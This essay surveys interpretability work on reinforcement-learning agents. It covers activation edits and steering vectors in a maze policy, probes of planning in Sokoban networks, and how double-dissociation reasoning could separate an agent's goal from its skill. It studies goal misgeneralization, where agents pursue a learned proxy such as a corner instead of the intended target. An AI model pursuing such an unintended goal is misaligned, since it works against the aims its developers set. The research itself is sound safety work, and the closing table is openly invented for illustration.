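The effect was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The copies changed the agent's move probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese could be anywhere and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. So the cheese's position mattered only in the cheese-tracking channels, and only slightly. This average probably understates the effect, because a change at a single fork can redirect the agent without changing its moves on most other squares.

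### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues next changed one of 32,768 activations, setting it to +5.5 at a chosen position in channel 55, and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the agent's usual route to the top right. In the discussion of their online write-up, one of the researchers guessed that editing about 11 activations would send the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 percent of the time.

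To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and tried every open square as a target. For each square, they took the direct route from the start and calculated

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities the agent gave to the t correct moves. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At a steady 0.647 per move, an agent has about one chance in 6,000 of walking a 20-step route without a wrong move, and at 0.695 about one in 1,400, though it can also go wrong, turn back and still arrive. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

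A low score on this measure could mean that the agent is not attracted to the square, or that it is attracted but navigates badly. The first explanation seems more likely for most failures, because the edited agent sometimes ignored the marked place much as the original agent sometimes ignored the cheese. When the researchers set all of channel 55 to zero, the agent became slightly but reliably less inclined to seek cheese. Its behaviour didn't visibly change in any other way, so its navigation evidently doesn't depend on that channel. The effect on cheese-seeking may have been small because ten other channels carry similar information.

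### Vectors that weaken or strengthen a tendency

The researchers also changed all 128 channels at once, using differences between pairs of runs. They ran the network on a maze with and without its cheese and defined

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

If the activations were (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). The researchers computed the vector with the agent at the start of the maze, then subtracted it at every step. At the start, subtracting it restores the activations for a maze without cheese. It may not do so elsewhere, because the activations also depend on where the agent is.

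Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. It usually carried on towards the top right instead. Random numbers of similar size made its behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the cheese vector did more than disturb the network. But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more.

The researchers made a second vector by comparing a maze with an altered version whose open squares reached further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, and in one maze it went all the way there instead of stopping short. Subtracting the vector didn't make the agent less likely to go there. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which suggests that the two tendencies are at least partly independent.

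The cheese vector could only weaken the agent's pursuit of cheese, and the corner vector could only strengthen its pursuit of the corner. If each vector set the strength of a goal, it should be able to both strengthen and weaken the pursuit of that goal.

### A new goal or a false belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the cheese-tracking channels as representations of a goal. A reader of their online write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is. In that case, the edited agent would still be pursuing cheese, but in the wrong place.

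Much of the evidence favours the view that subtracting the cheese vector gives the agent a false belief that there is no cheese, rather than reducing its desire for cheese. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, though the results differed in a few mazes. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. That limit is expected if the vector hides cheese at a particular location, whereas a vector that reduced desire should have worked wherever the cheese was. The false-belief view also explains why adding the vector did nothing, since a stronger signal that cheese is present gives no new information to an agent that can already see it.

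The corner vector may have a similar explanation. The researchers suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But it is the difference between two maze layouts, so it could equally make the network represent an open path at the top right that isn't there.

One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a place that, when there is cheese in the maze, matches the cheese's location. On this view, changing the network's representation of that location counts as changing its motivation, and we should expect any motivation to consist of parts that are not themselves motivations. The researchers also had some evidence that the channels differ in function. For example, editing channel 42 influenced the agent only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel may contribute to a slightly different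 tendency to pursue cheese.

The reply is right that a goal must be made of simpler parts, but it defines motivation so broadly that seeing the cheese is part of wanting it. That leaves no way to ask whether an agent has a wrong goal or a wrong belief. The reader argued that the difference matters for control, because changing the beliefs of a clever agent with complicated plans would not reliably make it put red balls in a blue basket, whereas changing its values might. The researcher agreed that editing beliefs would not give that kind of control, and said the project was more about understanding how motivations are built.

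Editing these channels alone cannot show whether they hold a belief about where the cheese is or the agent's current target. Cheese is the only object this agent ever had to find, so the two were the same square throughout its training. A better test would use an agent that has learned to fetch either cheese or a gem, depending on a coloured signal in the image. While the agent is fetching the gem, a researcher would mark an empty square in its cheese-tracking channels. The agent should carry on to the gem if those channels hold a belief about the cheese, but turn towards the marked square if they hold its current target.

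In the existing network, the corresponding edit would leave the cheese-tracking channels unchanged and alter how later layers use them. A researcher could try to reverse the channels' influence on the agent's moves. If the agent then avoided the cheese wherever it was, but still found its way around, the channels would contain the cheese's location and the later weights would produce the attraction to it. That would be much better evidence of a separable objective than making the agent walk to a marked square.

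On either reading, the cheese-tracking channels probably don't cause this agent's goal failure, because they follow the cheese around the maze, even to places where the agent tends to ignore it. If the agent's only problem were that it detected distant cheese too faintly, it should have pursued the cheese more when the researchers added the cheese vector, and it didn't. It therefore seems closer to the indifferent agent, which recognizes the object but isn't drawn to it, than to the context-bound agent, which doesn't recognize the object outside its usual surroundings.

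### Where the target and the route merge

Another reader of the write-up predicted that subtracting the cheese vector would work at any layer until the network switched from interpreting the image to planning its moves. It worked about halfway through, so the switch to planning should come in a later layer. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same maze network, where several channels seem to represent directions to move in.

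The investigation started with two mazes that differed by a single wall. The path to the cheese went up in the first and right in the second, and channel 121 had a total activation of 36.7 in the first and 1.9 in the second. In mazes like those used in training, a total above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up from the agent. When the cheese was elsewhere, a total that high often meant that the path to the corner, rather than to the cheese, went up, and the agent still went up about 95 percent of the time.

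Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right. When its total was above 30 at a fork, the agent went right in 98 percent of cases, both in mazes like the training mazes and in other mazes. In the training-like mazes, going right always led to the cheese. In the others, it led to the cheese in 33 percent of cases and to the corner in 65 percent.

The investigator tested whether channel 121 caused the agent to go up by setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner of each maze, so going up was usually a mistake. The agent found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, compared with 40 percent before the edit. The edit helped in 15.7 percent of the mazes and hurt in 3.5 percent.

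Channel 121's "go up" instruction already combines a destination with a route. Without the channel, the agent would presumably do worse in mazes where the cheese is above it, so the edit removed some useful navigation along with some of the pull towards the corner. An engineer trying to separate goals from capabilities in this network has a better chance in the middle layers, where channels still represent places, than at the end, where they represent moves.

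### Networks that plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. A type of network called DRC plays the game well and plays better when it has extra time before moving. It has no built-in model of the game, but it has a memory and runs through its three layers three times before each move.

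*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes probes that recover an agent's plan from its network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box off that square and in which direction. Another predicts the agent's movements. Drawn on the board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the predicted routes became more accurate, as expected if the network was still planning.

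The researchers then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, and used the probes to find which changes in activation meant "never go here" and "go this way". They added the "never go here" change to squares on the short route and the "go this way" change at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the final layer, this worked in 98.8 percent of levels when they redirected the agent and 80.6 percent when they redirected a box. Random changes of similar size worked in 27.8 percent of levels for the agent and 4.1 percent for a box.

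These edits changed the agent's route but not its goal for the boxes, and it could still solve the level. Without any edits, the agent sometimes switches which box it plans to move to which target, which also leaves its overall goal the same. An engineer can therefore edit a plan without changing the goal or the general ability to plan.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how a network of this type plans. They labelled its 96 channels by hand and found 59 that store future movements. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Eight other channels mainly mark objects, mostly the targets. The plan begins with short segments leading forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Learned filters extend each segment one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activations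 that travel back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers repeatedly erased the memory of the 59 path channels, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 41.3 percent when they erased the memory of 37 path channels chosen at random, and by 10.5 percent when they erased that of the 37 other channels. This is good evidence that the path channels store the plan. It is little evidence about the importance of the channels that mark targets, because the edit erased only what a channel had stored from earlier steps, and the network could detect the targets again from the next image.

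Another edit increased the network's skill. When the researchers made the path-extending filters 1.4 times as strong, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 board. It still pushed boxes onto targets, so the edit had improved its long-distance planning without changing its goal.

Separating the goal from the skill also requires the opposite edit, which gives the agent a new target and leaves its planning alone. The experiments in both studies redirected moves or routes but did not change the targets. Since plans grow backwards from the target squares, an engineer could try to make them grow from some other kind of square. But the network also uses the target channels to determine where to stop extending a path. Changing only the starting signal might produce plans that run past the new target, so the engineer would have to change the stopping signal as well. Neither change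 would alter the filters that extend paths, so it is plausible that goal and skill are separate variables here.

This agent's preference for short routes does not look separable from its ability to search. The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the path channels that represents a route's length or total penalty. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target first, while the longer one is still growing. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The preference is a by-product of how the network searches, so changing the search could change the preference too.

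Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a real mesa-optimizer, with its own internal search and objective. The evidence of search is strong. The objective is less explicit, since the researchers identify it with the path activations, which resemble estimates of how good each move is. If they are right, the same activations encode both the plan and the network's evaluation of it, so replacing the evaluation would also disturb the plan.

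### Agents that take their goal as an input

A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of the place it should reach separately from its observation of the current state, so anyone can give it a new goal without retraining it. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of changing each input in agents that had learned from recorded movements of simulated robots in mazes.

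One way to describe a goal g is by its distances from a set of landmarks a₁ to a_K:

φ(g) = [d(a₁, g), …, d(a_K, g)]

Researchers usually train a network to estimate these distances. Sakib and colleagues calculated them exactly from the map, with 256 landmarks in the larger tasks. They then made the description worse in stages and finally replaced it with random numbers, using a fixed set for each square of the maze. They also tried attaching the same kinds of code to the agent's description of its own position. On a large maze for an ant-like robot, one training method gave these success rates:

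| What the agent received | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Learned goal code | 32 |
| Exact goal code | 30 |
| Random goal code | 32 |
| Exact code for its own position | 65 |
| Random code for its own position | 72 |
| Learned goal code and position features | 84 |

The position features in the last row don't require a map. They convert the agent's two coordinates into 256 waves of different lengths and directions, which makes it easier for the network to tell positions apart. The coordinates are only 2 of the 29 numbers this robot observes. Similar changes did not help in a simpler task where the coordinates were 2 of 4 numbers.

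The goal can still matter to these agents, because a random code identifies one square of the maze even though it contains no information about distance. The agents could learn during training which square each code stood for. To give an agent a wrong goal, a researcher would have to train it with one set of codes and then supply the code for a different square. The agent would presumably head for that square with whatever skill it had.

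Sakib and colleagues also trained new agents for each version of the codes, so their results show which information helps an agent learn, but not how damage to part of a finished network would affect it. A success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that went straight to the wrong place from one that got stuck. Better information about its position probably improved the robot's navigation, but the figures alone can't confirm that.

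Further tests suggest that the network does not keep the goal and the observation apart. In the standard design, the goal code sits beside the observation. When the agent's current state instead determined which entries of the goal code to focus on, success rose from 30 to 63 percent with exact distances, but by only about 4 points with the learned code. Accurate information about the goal can therefore help a great deal if the network can combine it with information about where the agent is. An agent can have a separate input for its goal and still depend on a shared process to use it.

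### Planners that propose their own targets

In the planners described in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a generator proposes targets and a separate evaluator estimates whether the agent can reach them. The thesis reports that most planners that generate their own targets accept all of them, including impossible ones, and that adding an evaluator considerably improved several of these planners. A target may be impossible to reach permanently, such as a square inside a solid wall, or only temporarily, such as a room whose door is locked.

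The evaluator helps only if its estimates are sound. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) warns that an evaluator with false estimates can still favour impossible targets, and that more training of the wrong kind won't correct the problem.

Suppose a mouse scores each target by multiplying its value by the estimated chance of reaching it. A sealed room has a value of 10 and an open room has a value of 5. If the evaluator wrongly estimates a 90 percent chance for the sealed room and correctly estimates 80 percent for the open room, the scores are 9 and 4, so the mouse heads for the sealed room. If the evaluator correctly estimated no chance of reaching the sealed room, that room would score 0 and the mouse would go to the open one.

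The faulty mouse looks like a skilled agent with the wrong goal if the maze lets it walk a long way towards the sealed room, but it looks incompetent if it starts beside the room's wall and keeps pushing against it. Correcting the evaluator would fix both behaviours without changing the values of the rooms or the mouse's ability to walk to them. The fault is in the mouse's beliefs about its own abilities, which help determine what it pursues.

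## Double dissociation: what it proves and what it does not

Editing small agents has not settled whether their goals and skills depend on separate parts. The usual test for separate parts is double dissociation, which neuropsychologists developed by studying people with brain injuries. When a lesion, or local injury, impairs one task and spares another, the result is a single dissociation. If another lesion does the reverse, the two results together are a double dissociation.

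The best-known double dissociation concerns language. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) describes Paul Broca's patients, who had damage towards the back of the left frontal lobe and could not speak, but understood speech fairly normally. Carl Wernicke's patients had damage in the temporal lobe, and could speak but understood little. These cases suggest that producing and understanding speech depend on different parts of the brain, but they could also have other explanations.

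### Why a single dissociation is weak evidence

Someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because running demands more of the knee. As Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, this doesn't show that walking makes no use of the knee. The psychologist Karl Lashley similarly found that destroying more than 15 percent of a rat's cortex, anywhere in the cortex, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, but a simpler maze habit survived the loss of as much as 50 percent.

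Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 with this problem in mind. Davies (2010) explains the reasoning in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes can impair a patient's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This could be because the temporal lobes serve only sight, or because they serve both senses and sight is more vulnerable to damage. A patient with damage elsewhere who could tell things apart by sight but not by touch would be evidence against the second explanation.

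Suppose two tasks depend on the same part of the brain, and an injury leaves that part with a fraction r of its capacity. A patient scores 100r percent on the hard task and 200r percent on the easy one, up to a maximum of 100. With r = 0.6, the scores are 60 and 100, which is a single dissociation. No value of r gives a higher score on the hard task than on the easy one, so a patient who does better on the hard task must have some other kind of damage.

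The reverse pattern is less decisive if the performance curves cross. Suppose task 1 withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while task 2 declines steadily:

| Capacity remaining (percent) | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 95 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |

Patient A has 70 percent of the capacity left and does better on task 1, while Patient B has 20 percent left and does better on task 2. Their patterns are opposite even though both have damage to the same part.

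Tim Shallice's solution, which Davies adopts, is to compare the patients with each other on each task. Here A does better than B on both tasks, but Shallice requires A to do better on task 1 and B to do better on task 2. Different amounts of damage to one shared part can't produce the pattern he requires, provided that losing capacity never improves a score. If A does better on task 1, A must have more capacity left, so A will do at least as well as B on task 2.

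The differences must also be large enough to rule out chance. Scoring just above the normal cut-off on one task and just below it on the other is weak evidence of a dissociation. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, therefore propose that the patient's two scores should differ significantly from each other.

A double dissociation is most persuasive when an accepted theory rules out one half of it. In the 1960s, the dominant theory of memory held that information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, he could repeat six digits but could not form long-term memories of new events. Then Elizabeth Warrington described KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Shallice at first told her this was impossible. Their findings shifted opinion towards a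 theory in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

### The inference, premise by premise

The argument from two patients to two separate parts runs roughly as follows:

1. One patient does well on task 1 and badly on task 2, and another does the reverse.
2. Both patients' minds were organized in the same way before their injuries.
3. An injury removes or weakens parts of that organization, and the remaining parts go on working as before.
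4. Different amounts of damage to one shared part can't explain both patients.
5. The best remaining explanation is that each task depends on a part that the other doesn't need.
6. Therefore there are probably two such parts.

Davies calls the second premise universality and the third subtractivity. Both are open to doubt. People may differ in how they divide a task such as reading between two routes, so the same injury could affect two people differently. Recovery can also change the pattern of impairment. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that read single words and then retrained it. Immediately after the damage, word frequency affected regular and irregular words only slightly differently, but retraining turned this small difference into a strong dissociation. A patient tested months after an injury may have gone through a similar change.

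The fifth premise has attracted the most objections. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who can eat peanuts but not prawns and another who can eat prawns but not peanuts. We would be wrong to infer that people digest the two foods with separate systems, since nearly all of the process is shared. This objection is weaker than it looks, because some part of the process must still be specific to each food, and even a tiny part can matter a great deal. If a few activations set an agent's target and everything else is shared, an engineer still has those activations to repair.

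Another of Chater's examples is a stronger objection to the premise. One athlete gets blisters that ruin their javelin throwing but not their shot-putting, and another gets blisters that do the reverse. Both sports use the whole hand, so neither patch of skin is specific to one sport, but they put pressure on different places. A double dissociation can occur even when two tasks use every part equally, if they differ in what can replace a damaged part. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit.

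A double dissociation can occur even when a system has no discrete parts. Shallice considers two people with blind spots. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and the other has the reverse pattern. They form a double dissociation, but the cells that handle those two positions belong to one continuous map.

### A stricter pattern

The fourth premise assumes that losing capacity never helps. Suppose two typists differ only in how cautious they are, and the cautious one is more accurate but slower. Each beats the other on one test, so they meet Shallice's requirement, although a single trait explains both differences.

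Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can mimic double dissociations as well as single dissociations. They also object that the usual reasoning depends on selective influence, roughly the assumption that an injury or experiment affects one process and leaves the others alone. They propose looking instead for a reversed association, which requires one comparison in which scores on both tasks rise and another in which one score rises while the other falls.

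A third typist shows how it works:

| Typist | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 60 | 90 |
| Cautious | 90 | 60 |
| Tired | 50 | 50 |

The cautious typist is faster and more accurate than the tired one, and slower but more accurate than the reckless one. If caution always improves accuracy and always reduces speed, it can explain the difference from the reckless typist, but not why the cautious typist is faster than the tired one. A single trait that always improves both scores can explain only the difference from the tired typist. The typists must therefore differ in at least two ways.

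The argument still assumes that each score moves in only one direction as the trait increases. Without that assumption, a single process can produce any pattern, as Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence*. Davies describes a network that Christopher Kello and colleagues trained on a set of items. They then changed one number, the gain, which multiplies the input to each hidden unit. At low gain, the network was better at new items than at exceptions to the rule, and at high gain the reverse was true. If performance on each task peaks near the normal gain, changing this one number could produce even a reversed association.

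Kadlec and van Rooij also correct Dunn and Kirsner's stronger claim that a reversed association shows the underlying processes are independent. Suppose one process has strength p and another has strength −p², so that the first completely determines the second. Let the score on task 1 be their sum, p − p², and the score on task 2 be p. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, both scores rise, the first from 0.16 to 0.25. As p rises further to 0.9, the first score falls to 0.09 while the second keeps rising. This is a reversed association, yet the processes are not independent. The pattern can show that more than one process is at work, but not that one can be changed without the other.

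### Damaging a network on purpose

Researchers who build a network know what its parts are, so they can check whether a double dissociation leads to the right conclusion. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, built a network that read 40 words by way of their meanings. The words came in pairs, one concrete and one abstract, that differed by one letter, such as TART and TACT. The network passed the letters through 10 intermediate units to 98 units that stood for features of meaning, such as "sweet" or "has duration". Another 10 units formed a loop with the meaning units and corrected errors in the meaning. A further network turned the meaning into a pronunciation.

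They removed random sets of connections, 50 times for each place and each amount of damage. On average, the damaged networks read these shares of the words correctly:

| Connections removed | Concrete words (percent) | Abstract words (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| 20 percent of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 78.9 | 78.8 |
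| 70 percent of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |

The first and last rows form a double dissociation that meets Shallice's requirement. Two real patients showed a similar pattern. One read 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract ones, while the other read 36 percent of concrete words and 55 percent of abstract ones.

Plaut and Shallice's network had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words, and it used all its connections for both. They gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and abstract words only 4.7. Words with many features make better use of the clean-up loop, so they survive damage to the direct path from the letters. Abstract words get little help from the loop, so they depend more on the direct path and lose less when the loop fails. Plaut argued in 1995 that this was a double dissociation without modularity. *Commentary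 on Thomas* points out that, under standard reasoning, the result would have counted as evidence of separate modules for the two kinds of word.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks that the dispute is mostly about the word "module". The direct path and the clean-up loop are different parts that do different work, and the double dissociation detected that difference. This seems right, but it leaves a serious problem for anyone who can observe only the behaviour. The lesions showed that two places mattered differently for two lists of words. Anyone who concluded that one place handled concrete words would have got that idea from the experimenters' choice of lists. Damage that affects tests of an agent's goal more than tests of its skill could mislead researchers in the same way.

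The results also varied a lot around the averages. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They looked for the same effect in a simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to meanings and another among the meaning units. They trained 10 versions, made 10 copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections in one set or the other. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words at every level of damage. Damage to the connections among meaning units nearly always reduced performance more on concrete words.

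Malharin and colleagues conclude that damage within a single set of connections can produce a double dissociation. However, they counted any difference between the two kinds of word as a dissociation, including some that were probably too small to meet Crawford and colleagues' criterion. Damage among the meaning units had a consistent effect, which is more informative because it shows that a simple network can learn to divide the work even when its designers give it few parts.

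Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow looked for extreme cases in a network that had learned noun plurals and verb past tenses by a single route. As Davies reports, they made 13,720 damaged copies, removing a random 1 percent of the connections from each. On their strictest definition, a copy counted only if it kept at least 95 percent of the network's normal performance on one kind of verb and no more than 50 percent on the other. In 126 copies, performance held up on regular verbs and fell on irregular ones, and in one copy the reverse happened. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, call such apparent double dissociations the expected tails of a bell curve. If researchers examine enough damaged networks, or enough patients, a few will probably be extreme in either direction.

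### Small networks and specialized units

Some of these results may depend on the size of the network. Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that networks in which all the units help process both regular and irregular items should show only single dissociations, with regular items surviving damage better. Networks learn regular items faster because training on one improves performance on the others, and items learned earlier and better usually withstand more damage.

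Small networks can break this pattern because a single unit may determine whether an output is correct. Suppose an output is correct when its total input is above 2.2. In a small network, the total might be 3, with 5 from one unit and −2 from another. Removing the unit that supplies 5 leaves −2, so the output is wrong. In a larger network, 100 units might each supply 0.03. Removing one leaves 2.97, and the output stays correct until 27 units have been removed. Which items a small network loses therefore depends largely on chance.

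Bullinaria measured this by dividing each contribution by the total. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, while in one with 100, very few were. Avoiding the problem may take tens or hundreds of times as many units as the task needs.

Bullinaria later found an exception to the 1995 conclusion. When irregular items appeared in training about 30 times as often as regular ones, the extra practice roughly offset their irregularity. Different types and amounts of damage could then produce a double dissociation even in a network whose units handled both kinds of item. The two effects had to be carefully balanced, but that can happen naturally. In English, for example, irregular verbs tend to be common. A double dissociation is therefore poor evidence of separate parts when the network has had more practice with one task than the other.

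Medler and colleagues asked whether dissociations reveal specialization that a network has learned for itself. They trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, to copy a pattern of eight binary digits, except that the last three digits had to be flipped if the first four were all the same. They then removed one hidden unit at a time. In an average network, removing any of about five units harmed performance on the exceptions more, and removing any of about four harmed performance on the ordinary patterns more. Removing any of the others affected both about equally or had no effect.

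In one network the researchers examined closely, the errors caused by removing a unit matched the unit's role. Ten units tracked single digits, and removing any of them mainly harmed performance on ordinary patterns. Three responded to the exceptions, and removing any of them mainly harmed performance on those. The remaining three had no clear role, and removing them did little. The researchers took greater variation in a unit's activation from pattern to pattern as a sign of specialization, and removing units with more variation caused more errors (R² = 0.78).

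The match was weaker in a network that learned to judge simple logical arguments. Removing one of its nine hidden units caused many errors on "if … then" problems and none on "not both" problems, but that unit responded to both kinds of problem. Someone who had seen only the errors would have described the unit's role too narrowly.

All these networks are small by Bullinaria's standard. Their double dissociations are still real, because single units had become specialized parts. But we can't expect a single unit to matter as much in a large network, where many units may share the same function.

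### An inference to the best explanation

The networks show that a double dissociation doesn't prove there are separate parts, though Teuber once called it "what is needed for conclusive proof". Davies replies that it doesn't need to be a proof, since no scientific evidence logically guarantees the theory that explains it. A double dissociation supports separate parts if they explain it better than the alternatives do. On this view, the networks give researchers more explanations to compare, but the method is still sound.

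Davies uses Bayes' rule to show how such a comparison could work. If DD is the double dissociation, then

P(two routes | DD) / P(one route | DD) = [P(DD | two routes) / P(DD | one route)] × [P(two routes) / P(one route)]

The last ratio compares how plausible the theories were before the double dissociation, and the ratio before it measures how strongly the dissociation favours two routes.

Plunkett and Bandelow's results supply one of these numbers. If we pick two of their damaged networks at random, the chance of getting one of each pattern is

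2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720)

or about 1.3 in a million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 1 in 1,000 for a network with two routes. The evidence would then favour two routes by a factor of about 750. If other evidence had made one route 10,000 times as plausible, one route would still be ahead by about 13 to 1. A double dissociation can be strong evidence and still not settle the matter.

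This calculation applies to two patients picked at random, but researchers write about patients who are unusual. If the rarer pattern occurs in 1 of every 13,720 damaged networks, a search through 13,720 of them has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. We should compare how often a search of that size would succeed under each theory. If nobody knows how many patients went unreported, it is very hard to say how surprising a published pair is.

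How often each pattern in a double dissociation occurs also matters. In the network with one route, one pattern was 126 times as common as the other. Plunkett and Bandelow note that a theory with separate parts doesn't require such an imbalance. Two common patterns are therefore much better evidence of separate parts than a common pattern with a single exception.

Teuber's definition required the two patients to have lesions in different places, but many later psychologists dropped this requirement because they were studying the mind rather than the brain. Davies argues that the requirement is useful. If damage in one place repeatedly impairs task 1 and damage in another repeatedly impairs task 2, the pattern is unlikely to be luck. Plaut and Shallice's network would show the same pattern, however, so separate locations are evidence of different functions but don't show what those functions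 are.

### When the damaged system is an artificial network

A double dissociation is good evidence of separate parts when each lesion clearly harms a different task more than the other lesion does, and when the result holds for many lesions in the same places but not for random lesions of the same size. The tasks should be about equally familiar, and researchers should test them before any relearning. The network should also be large enough that its answers rarely depend on a single unit. Neuropsychologists can seldom meet all these conditions, because they can't choose where an injury occurs and each patient usually has only one.

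Even in laboratory animals, where researchers choose which cells to switch off, they can't hold the rest of a brain circuit fixed while they change one part of it, as Mace (2025) points out in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*. Many explanations may then fit the same result. In experiments on how mice remember a place where they received shocks, the findings were consistent with at least six proposed functions of one brain region, the dentate gyrus.

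Researchers can copy an artificial network, damage a different part of each copy, and give every copy the same inputs. Because the copies start out identical, researchers don't have to assume, as they do with two patients, that they were alike before the damage. They can also increase the damage in steps and measure the performance curves that neuropsychologists have to guess. They can restore a missing part to confirm that the skill returns, or remove two parts together to test whether one compensates for the loss of the other. These advantages apply both to ablation studies of language models and to tests of whether an agent's goal and skill are separate.

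Subtractivity, the assumption that a lesion removes one part and leaves the rest working as before, is only partly safe here. With no further training, the remaining weights stay unchanged, but the layers after a lesion may receive activations unlike any they met in training. An agent could then fail a task because the lesion disrupts the rest of the network, even if the missing part did nothing for that task. Replacing the part's activations with typical values, or with values from another run, often disrupts the network less than setting them to zero.

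Being able to repeat lesions also makes it easy to find a misleading pair. A researcher who tries thousands of lesions and keeps the two most striking ones has repeated Plunkett and Bandelow's search, and may have found only the two extremes of a single distribution of effects. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the lesions using one set of tests and measuring their effects on another, preferably in several networks trained from different random starts. The part with the same function may be somewhere else in a new network, so the researcher has to find it by the same procedure instead of damaging the same units.

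## Testing for separate goal and competence circuits

A researcher can test whether an agent's goal and skill depend on separate parts of its network by damaging copies of the network in different places and giving each copy two scores, one for what it pursues and one for how well it reaches its target. Suppose the agent has trained in random mazes that contain a piece of cheese, a gem and several pits. Reaching the cheese earns 10 points and reaching the gem earns 5. The episode ends when the agent reaches either one or falls into a pit. The trained agent nearly always heads for the cheese, but it goes to the gem if there is no cheese.

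### A goal score and a competence score

The goal score comes from mazes where both objects are within reach and equally far away. The researcher counts how often the agent reaches the cheese first, then corrects for accidental contact, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did when they treated a rate of 80 percent as a full preference. The same correction works for other accident rates. Let f be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the cheese first, a the rate of accidental contact, and g the share in which it was heading for the cheese. Then

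f = g(1 − a) + (1 − g)a

which gives the goal score

g = (f − a) / (1 − 2a)

If a is 0.2, an f of 0.8 gives a goal score of 1, and an f of 0.2 gives a score of 0. The researcher must remeasure a for each damaged copy, because a clumsy agent bumps into more things. Episodes in which the agent reaches neither object don't count towards f.

The competence score is the length of the shortest route to whichever object the agent reached, divided by the number of steps it took. An episode scores 0 if the agent falls into a pit or runs out of time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the average number of steps instead, but they point out that an agent could take 4 steps in most levels and get stuck in the rest, and its average might be 200, which is worse than moving at random. An agent that takes the shortest route in 60 percent of levels and gets stuck in the others has a competence score of 0.6, which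 describes its performance more fairly.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show what a double dissociation would look like:

| Condition | Reached cheese first | Accidental contact | Goal score | Competence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Lesion A | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Lesion B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Random lesion of the same size | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

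Lesion A sends the agent to the gem with almost its usual skill. Lesion B makes the agent clumsy but hardly changes its goal. After Lesion B, the agent reached the cheese first in 63 percent of episodes, down from 77 percent. Without correction, that drop would have suggested a weaker preference for cheese, but the correction attributes it to accidents.

### Competence shows only when the agent has a target

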